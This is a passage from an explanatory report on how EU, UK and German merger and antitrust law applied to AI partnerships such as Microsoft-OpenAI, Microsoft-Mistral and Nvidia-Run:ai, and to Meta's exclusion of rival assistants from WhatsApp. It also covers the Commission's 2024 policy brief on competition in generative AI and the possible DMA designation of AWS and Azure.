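A company with a small stake in a developer can still influence it if their contracts make the developer dependent. *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that under UK law a commercial agreement can create material influence without any shareholding. The CMA looked at Mistral's use of Azure, the sale of its models there and the convertible loan. In May 2024 it decided that the partnership did not qualify for review because Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral.

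The Commission has not announced a result of its own. Vestager did not mention Mistral in her June speech, and Kowalski and colleagues cite the partnership only as an example of a developer securing computing power from a larger company. They quote Microsoft's announcement that the Mistral Large model would appear "first on Azure", wording that suggests Microsoft did not expect to be the model's only distributor.

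Neither the Commission nor the Bundeskartellamt has published an analysis of the deal under merger law, so the answers below are inferences from the legal tests and the known terms.

| Test | Requirement | Mistral deal | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU concentration | Lasting decisive influence | Under 1%, with no known veto or exclusivity | No |
| EU turnover | At least two companies with EU sales above €100 million each, even by the easier route | Mistral was less than a year old | No |
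| Article 22 | A concentration, among other conditions | No control | No |
| German concentration | 25% of capital or votes, or material competitive influence | Under 1%, with no known exclusivity | Very unlikely |
| German turnover | Target's German sales above €17.5 million | Mistral was less than a year old | Almost certainly not |
| German transaction value | Price above €400 million, plus substantial German operations | €15 million | No |

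Microsoft would have had to pay almost 27 times as much for the Mistral deal to reach the German price threshold. OpenAI is a close case under several of these tests, but Mistral is not close under any of them. Only undisclosed terms that made Mistral heavily dependent on Microsoft would change the conclusion on influence, and the deal would still fall below every threshold.

### Nvidia, Run:ai and national call-in powers

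After Illumina, a deal below the thresholds can still reach the Commission through a national "call-in" power. Italy used its power when the AI chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software shares out work among AI chips. Run:ai had negligible revenue, according to EU Reporter, but Italian law allows the competition authority to call in a deal that may pose concrete risks to competition. Italy then referred the case to the Commission, which accepted it on 31 October 2024 and later cleared the purchase without conditions. *Catch me if you can*, by the law firm Weil, identifies the case as the first Article 22 referral that the Commission accepted after Illumina.

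Nvidia sued despite winning clearance. *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out two grounds. Nvidia argues that Italy's power is too loosely defined and discretionary to support a referral, so accepting one breaches the Illumina judgment and the principle of legal certainty. It also argues that Italy made its request too late.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, heard Nvidia's challenge to the Commission's review of its Run:ai deal on 11 and 12 March, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026). Nvidia called the referral an "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without new legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The court had not ruled by 5 December 2026, but a judgment is expected in mid-December.

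Both sides can cite the Illumina judgment. Italian law covered the deal after the call-in, as the judgment requires. But the Court also stressed legal certainty, and a call-in power that depends on an authority's view of the risks does little to provide it.

The outcome will matter beyond Nvidia. MLex reports that a growing number of European countries have introduced call-in powers, which are meant to catch deals like the $700 million Run:ai purchase. If Nvidia wins, national authorities could still review such deals but might have to do so separately. States without their own merger law can still refer deals to the Commission. The European Commission noted that the General Court upheld its acceptance of one such referral in a case brought by the brewer Brasserie Nationale.

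Call-in powers would help with a deal like Inflection, but not with the OpenAI or Mistral partnerships, because Article 22 still requires control.

### The revised merger guidelines

The Commission is also rewriting its guidance on how it assesses mergers. It published a draft of its *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) on 30 April, with a notice that the text was not yet its official position. It aims to finish the review in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to its *Review merger guidelines* page.

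The draft EU merger guidelines pay more attention to minority stakes. Mondaq's *The draft revised EU merger guidelines*, a legal commentary, describes the draft's structured framework for shareholdings that do not confer control. *EU merger control reimagined*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that the draft covers access to commercially sensitive information and the "entrenchment" of a dominant position. Both could be relevant to AI partnerships, because a cloud company may learn a developer's plans or use its models to strengthen an existing business.

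But the guidelines concern how the Commission assesses a merger once it has the power to review it. They cannot change the definition of a concentration in Article 3. If Microsoft bought another AI developer, the Commission could consider how Microsoft's stake in OpenAI affected competition between the two developers. It still could not review the OpenAI stake itself as a merger unless that stake gave Microsoft control. Only lawmakers could change that requirement. The Commission proposed extending the Merger Regulation to some non-controlling stakes in a 2014 white paper, but it never introduced a bill.

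## The Commission's inquiry into contract terms and its 2024 policy brief

The Commission concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but the two companies' contracts could still be challenged. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024) said that companies in a partnership that is not a merger must still follow the antitrust rules. By then her officials had been asking about exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI for several months.

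### What the Commission would have to prove

Under Article 101, the Commission must show that an agreement restricts competition by its nature or through its effects. Price-fixing between rivals is harmful by nature, so the Commission does not have to prove its effect on the market. An exclusivity clause between a supplier and a customer is rarely harmful by nature, because it often has a legitimate purpose.

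OpenAI promised to buy its computing power only from Azure. To assess this clause, the Commission would have to compare the actual market with the market as it would have been without the clause. It would need to determine how much demand the clause took away from rival cloud companies, for how long, and whether those companies could find comparable customers elsewhere.

If the Commission proves a restriction, the companies can still defend it under Article 101(3) by showing that the agreement brings real improvements, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. EU regulations known as block exemptions exempt some agreements from this test. The one for agreements between suppliers and buyers covers exclusive purchasing only if neither company's market share exceeds 30% and the obligation lasts no more than five years.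 Microsoft's 2023 contract with OpenAI ran for about eight years, so the computing exclusivity probably fell outside the exemption regardless of market share. The companies would then have had to defend it on its merits, though it would not automatically have been illegal.

Article 102 applies only to a dominant company, meaning one strong enough to act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. The Commission would have to define a market, show that Microsoft dominates it, and show that the exclusivity could shut out equally efficient rivals. Since the Court of Justice's 2017 Intel judgment, the Commission must look closely at whether the conduct could shut out such rivals if the company offers evidence that it could not. The company can also plead an objective justification.

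The Commission would find it hard to show that Microsoft is dominant in cloud computing as a whole. Azure is only the second-largest cloud service in the EU, behind Amazon Web Services, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). Microsoft has a stronger position in office software, but the Commission would then have to connect that position to a clause about computing power. Article 101 looks easier to apply because it does not require dominance.

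Vestager also pointed to the Court's Towercast judgment, which lets national authorities use antitrust law to examine completed mergers that escaped merger control. Because the judgment concerns abuse of dominance, the buyer must already be dominant. It would apply more readily to a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection than to the OpenAI partnership, where the Commission found no lasting control by Microsoft.

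### The call for contributions

The public part of the inquiry began on 9 January 2024 with the press release that disclosed the merger check on OpenAI. In it, the European Commission invited comments on competition in generative AI and, separately, in virtual worlds. The Commission had also requested information from several large digital companies and was investigating how their partnerships with AI developers affected the market.

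The European Commission's *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI* set out twelve questions on generative AI, with a deadline of 11 March. Respondents could choose which to answer. The Commission asked what a developer needs to build and distribute a model, what keeps newcomers out, and whether open-source models compete effectively with proprietary ones. It also asked whether companies active at several stages of production have an advantage, and why large companies invest in small AI providers. In the last two questions, it asked whether the EU needed to adapt its antitrust concepts or investigative tools.

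DG Competition received about 120 replies on generative AI and just over 50 on virtual worlds. Kowalski and colleagues report in their policy brief that most of the generative AI replies came from companies or business representatives. The rest came from academics, policy groups, competition authorities and other regulators, civil society, other government representatives and law firms. The department then held a workshop on 28 June with three panel discussions, where the French, Portuguese and Hungarian competition authorities presented their work on AI.

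Respondents disagreed about whether the EU needed new measures, most openly on virtual worlds. Some thought it too early to assume that there would be competition problems and considered the existing tools sufficient. Several others wanted to extend the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to more services and lower its thresholds. The same disagreement matters for AI, where later events partly support both views. The Commission has found ways to use its existing powers against large companies in AI markets, but the Illumina judgment exposed a gap in its power to review purchases of young companies.

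### The questions about exclusivity

In March 2024 the Commission sent formal requests for information under the antitrust rules to several large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. At the June workshop, according to the text reprinted by IEU Monitoring, Vestager said that officials had reviewed the replies and were sending a further request about the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors.

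She did not identify the clauses. The obvious candidates were OpenAI's obligation to use Azure, the API's exclusivity and Microsoft's exclusive licence. The Commission sends requests for information to gather facts, and receiving one does not mean a company has been accused of breaking the law.

The inquiry was still open that September. Kowalski and colleagues wrote that DG Competition was looking into "possible vertical or other concerns" about partnerships between large digital companies and AI developers. Vertical concerns involve companies at different stages of production, such as a cloud supplier and a developer.

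In her speech on 30 September, Vestager argued that Microsoft's investments in OpenAI fell outside merger control because they did not amount to a structural change as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners. This reasoning fits poorly with the contracts of the time, under which OpenAI could not freely choose another cloud company for its computing or to distribute its API. The exclusivity could restrict OpenAI's choice of partners without giving Microsoft control of its strategy, so the antitrust inquiry still mattered after the merger check.

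Microsoft and OpenAI removed the exclusivity in stages between January 2025 and April 2026. This left little reason to order an end to it, but did not make any earlier infringement lawful. The Commission can generally impose fines for up to five years after an infringement ends, so in principle it could still pursue the API exclusivity until 2031.

### Scarce inputs

The policy brief, a staff paper rather than the Commission's official position, appeared on 19 September 2024. It drew on the replies, the workshop, interviews and the department's own market investigations.

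Kowalski and colleagues start with what a developer needs and may struggle to obtain. Training a model takes very large amounts of good data. Copyright law was uncertain, licences from publishers were expensive, and synthetic data from other models could not fully replace real data. Start-ups without a rich backer could find licensing costs alone prohibitive.

Chips were scarce as well. At the end of 2023, buyers waited nearly twelve months for Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI work. The policy brief put the wait at three to four months when it was written, and the price at up to $30,000 or $40,000 a chip. A developer needs thousands of them. Renting capacity in the cloud avoids the purchase but is also expensive. According to press reports cited in the brief, this explains the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and Amazon and Anthropic, in which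 the developer gets computing at cost and the larger company gets access to the developer's technology.

The shortage of skilled staff was the other bottleneck. Start-ups could offer shares, but some respondents said they could not match the pay at large American companies. Replies did not suggest that many employers used contracts to stop AI engineers from joining competitors. The officials worried more about a large company hiring a start-up's whole team, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

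AI also differs from older digital markets in a way that favours large companies. Serving one more user costs a search engine or social network little, whereas every answer from a large model uses expensive computing power. A developer that attracts many users therefore needs more money and chips. The officials also saw some factors that reduce this advantage, including open-source models and smaller models that run on a phone.

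They also proposed ways to measure market power without relying on revenue, since many models did not yet earn much. An authority could measure the number of users, downloads, or requests from other companies' software, or the amount of text a model processes. A case against the exclusivity would need such measures, because OpenAI's 2023 sales would have understated its importance to cloud customers.

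### Five competition risks

Kowalski and colleagues list five risks and illustrate the first two at length. The no-poaching example in the table comes from their conclusion, and the table adds simple illustrations of margin squeezes and killer acquisitions.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| A large company blocks rivals from key inputs or gives one partner exclusive access | A cloud company reserves its AI computing for one developer |
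| A large model provider uses its power to limit choice in AI applications | A marketplace displays its owner's model more prominently than competing models |
| Competitors agree to compete less or exchange sensitive information | Two developers agree not to hire each other's engineers |
| A company active at several stages squeezes rivals' margins | A cloud company charges developers so much for computing that they cannot match the price of its own model |
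| A large company buys a young rival to protect its position | The buyer closes the start-up's competing product |

When Vestager presented the brief in September, she reduced its list of concerns to three groups: control of inputs, control of distribution, and acquisitions that remove future competitors. She put aggressive hiring in the last group and left out margin squeezes and agreements between competitors.

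### How the risks and benefits apply to Microsoft's deals

The policy brief's main example of blocked inputs is a cloud company that supplies only one developer. The OpenAI contract differs somewhat, because its exclusivity stopped OpenAI from buying computing from other providers but left Microsoft free to supply other developers. Microsoft agreed to provide computing to Mistral in February 2024.

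Microsoft could still have harmed other developers if it gave OpenAI so much of its scarce capacity, or such good prices, that those developers had to accept worse terms. The officials mention preferential access as a form of the same risk. Proving such harm would require Azure's prices and allocation records, which are not public.

A stronger argument is that the exclusivity harmed rival cloud companies, which lost a very large computing customer and could not offer OpenAI's models to their own customers through the API. The CMA found that the exclusivity had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with companies on other clouds, which supports this argument. But rivals could still sell AI services without OpenAI's models, since Amazon had a partnership with Anthropic and Meta's Llama models were openly available. The Commission would have to show that these alternatives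 were not good enough.

The partnership's benefits are easier to see. Kowalski and colleagues accept that partnerships can combine complementary skills to create products that would not otherwise exist, spread technical knowledge, and reduce costs or dependence when an input is scarce. OpenAI's researchers needed computing power, which Microsoft had, and Microsoft wanted better models. Together they developed products that each might have taken longer to produce alone.

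The other two benefits are less clear in this case. An exclusive licence restricts who can use the technology, although Microsoft made OpenAI's models available to its own cloud customers. Cheap computing lowered OpenAI's costs, but it also tied OpenAI to a single supplier.

Large benefits alone would not justify the exclusivity. Microsoft could argue that it would not have built specialised supercomputers for OpenAI if OpenAI could then take its models to Amazon. That argument was strong in 2019 but weakened as OpenAI's success reduced the risk. In April 2026 the partnership continued without the exclusive licence or API exclusivity, which suggests that the clauses were no longer indispensable by then but does not show when they stopped being so.

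Mistral is a much simpler case. Microsoft's deal gave a young company computing power and a route to customers, with no known exclusivity. Kowalski and colleagues say non-exclusive partnerships can promote competition by helping smaller developers become established. Launching a model "first on Azure" gives Microsoft a head start, but this does little harm if other clouds can offer the model soon afterwards. The Mistral deal, on its known terms, looks like the kind of partnership the officials wanted to encourage.

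### What has dated

Some of the brief's market facts are out of date. Its chip figures were already questionable when it appeared, because one of its footnotes cites an April 2024 article that put the wait for an H100 at eight to twelve weeks, shorter than the three to four months in the text. The H100 is also no longer the newest chip for AI work. The officials used OpenAI's exclusive computing partnership with Microsoft as a current example, but OpenAI can now use any cloud. OpenAI is also hard to describe as a small developer now that it has committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services.

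The brief's general concern about inputs remains more relevant than its figures, because a company can restrict access to computing whether a chip costs $30,000 or $60,000. Since 2024 the Commission has acted on two of the brief's other concerns, access to users and the difficulty of switching between cloud providers.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants

On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp for Business API, which businesses use to connect their software to the messaging service. Only Meta's own assistant remained available on WhatsApp. This resembled the second risk in the brief, that a large company uses its control over distribution to favour its own AI.

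The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta its preliminary objections in February 2026. Meta readmitted the assistants in March, for a fee. The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. It found that Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 and to be abusing that position, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026).

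The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before it finishes a case. The Commission needs to find only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Interim measures address the complaint that antitrust cases take too long for fast-moving markets.

Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the order let OpenAI and other large companies use a paid product for free. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029. In the full decision, which MLex summarises in *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. No court ruling on the order is known as of early December 2026,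 so by its terms it still applies.

A similar order against Microsoft in 2024 would have been harder to justify. Meta had an apparently dominant service and decided on its own to shut out rivals it had previously let use it. The Azure exclusivity, by contrast, was part of a contract that also gave OpenAI money and computing power, and Microsoft's dominance in the relevant market was much less certain.

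### Azure and the Digital Markets Act

The DMA lets the Commission impose duties on a large "gatekeeper" without first proving an abuse. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether the DMA should cover AWS and Azure. On 25 June 2026 it took the preliminary view that the DMA should cover both, even though neither met the numerical thresholds. It cited their large and long-established customer bases, high switching costs, and investment that seemed to have far outpaced competitors'.

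EUbusiness reports that the Commission reasoned partly that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships were a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure kept much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. The Bundeskartellamt had reasoned similarly about the OpenAI partnership in its 2024 Section 19a decision. The Commission's finding supports the theory that exclusive access to OpenAI's models gave Azure an advantage. It also suggests that Amazon could compete with its own AI tools and partnerships, so smaller cloud companies may have suffered more than AWS.

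Designation would require Microsoft to let customers move their data, make Azure work with rival services, and stop favouring its own products. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) adds that Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply and could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. These duties would address the switching problems that Kowalski and colleagues described, such as incompatible services and data that customers cannot easily move. They would probably not, by themselves, forbid Microsoft from signing an exclusive contract with another AI developer, which would remain a matter for Articles 101 and 102.

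AWS objected in June that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act, which from 12 January 2027 bans charges for switching providers, and that more rules could deter investment. Bloomberg reported in October that the Commission planned to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers in November, though the date could slip. Pritchard (2026) wrote on 6 December in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that the Commission had designated neither, although two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would.
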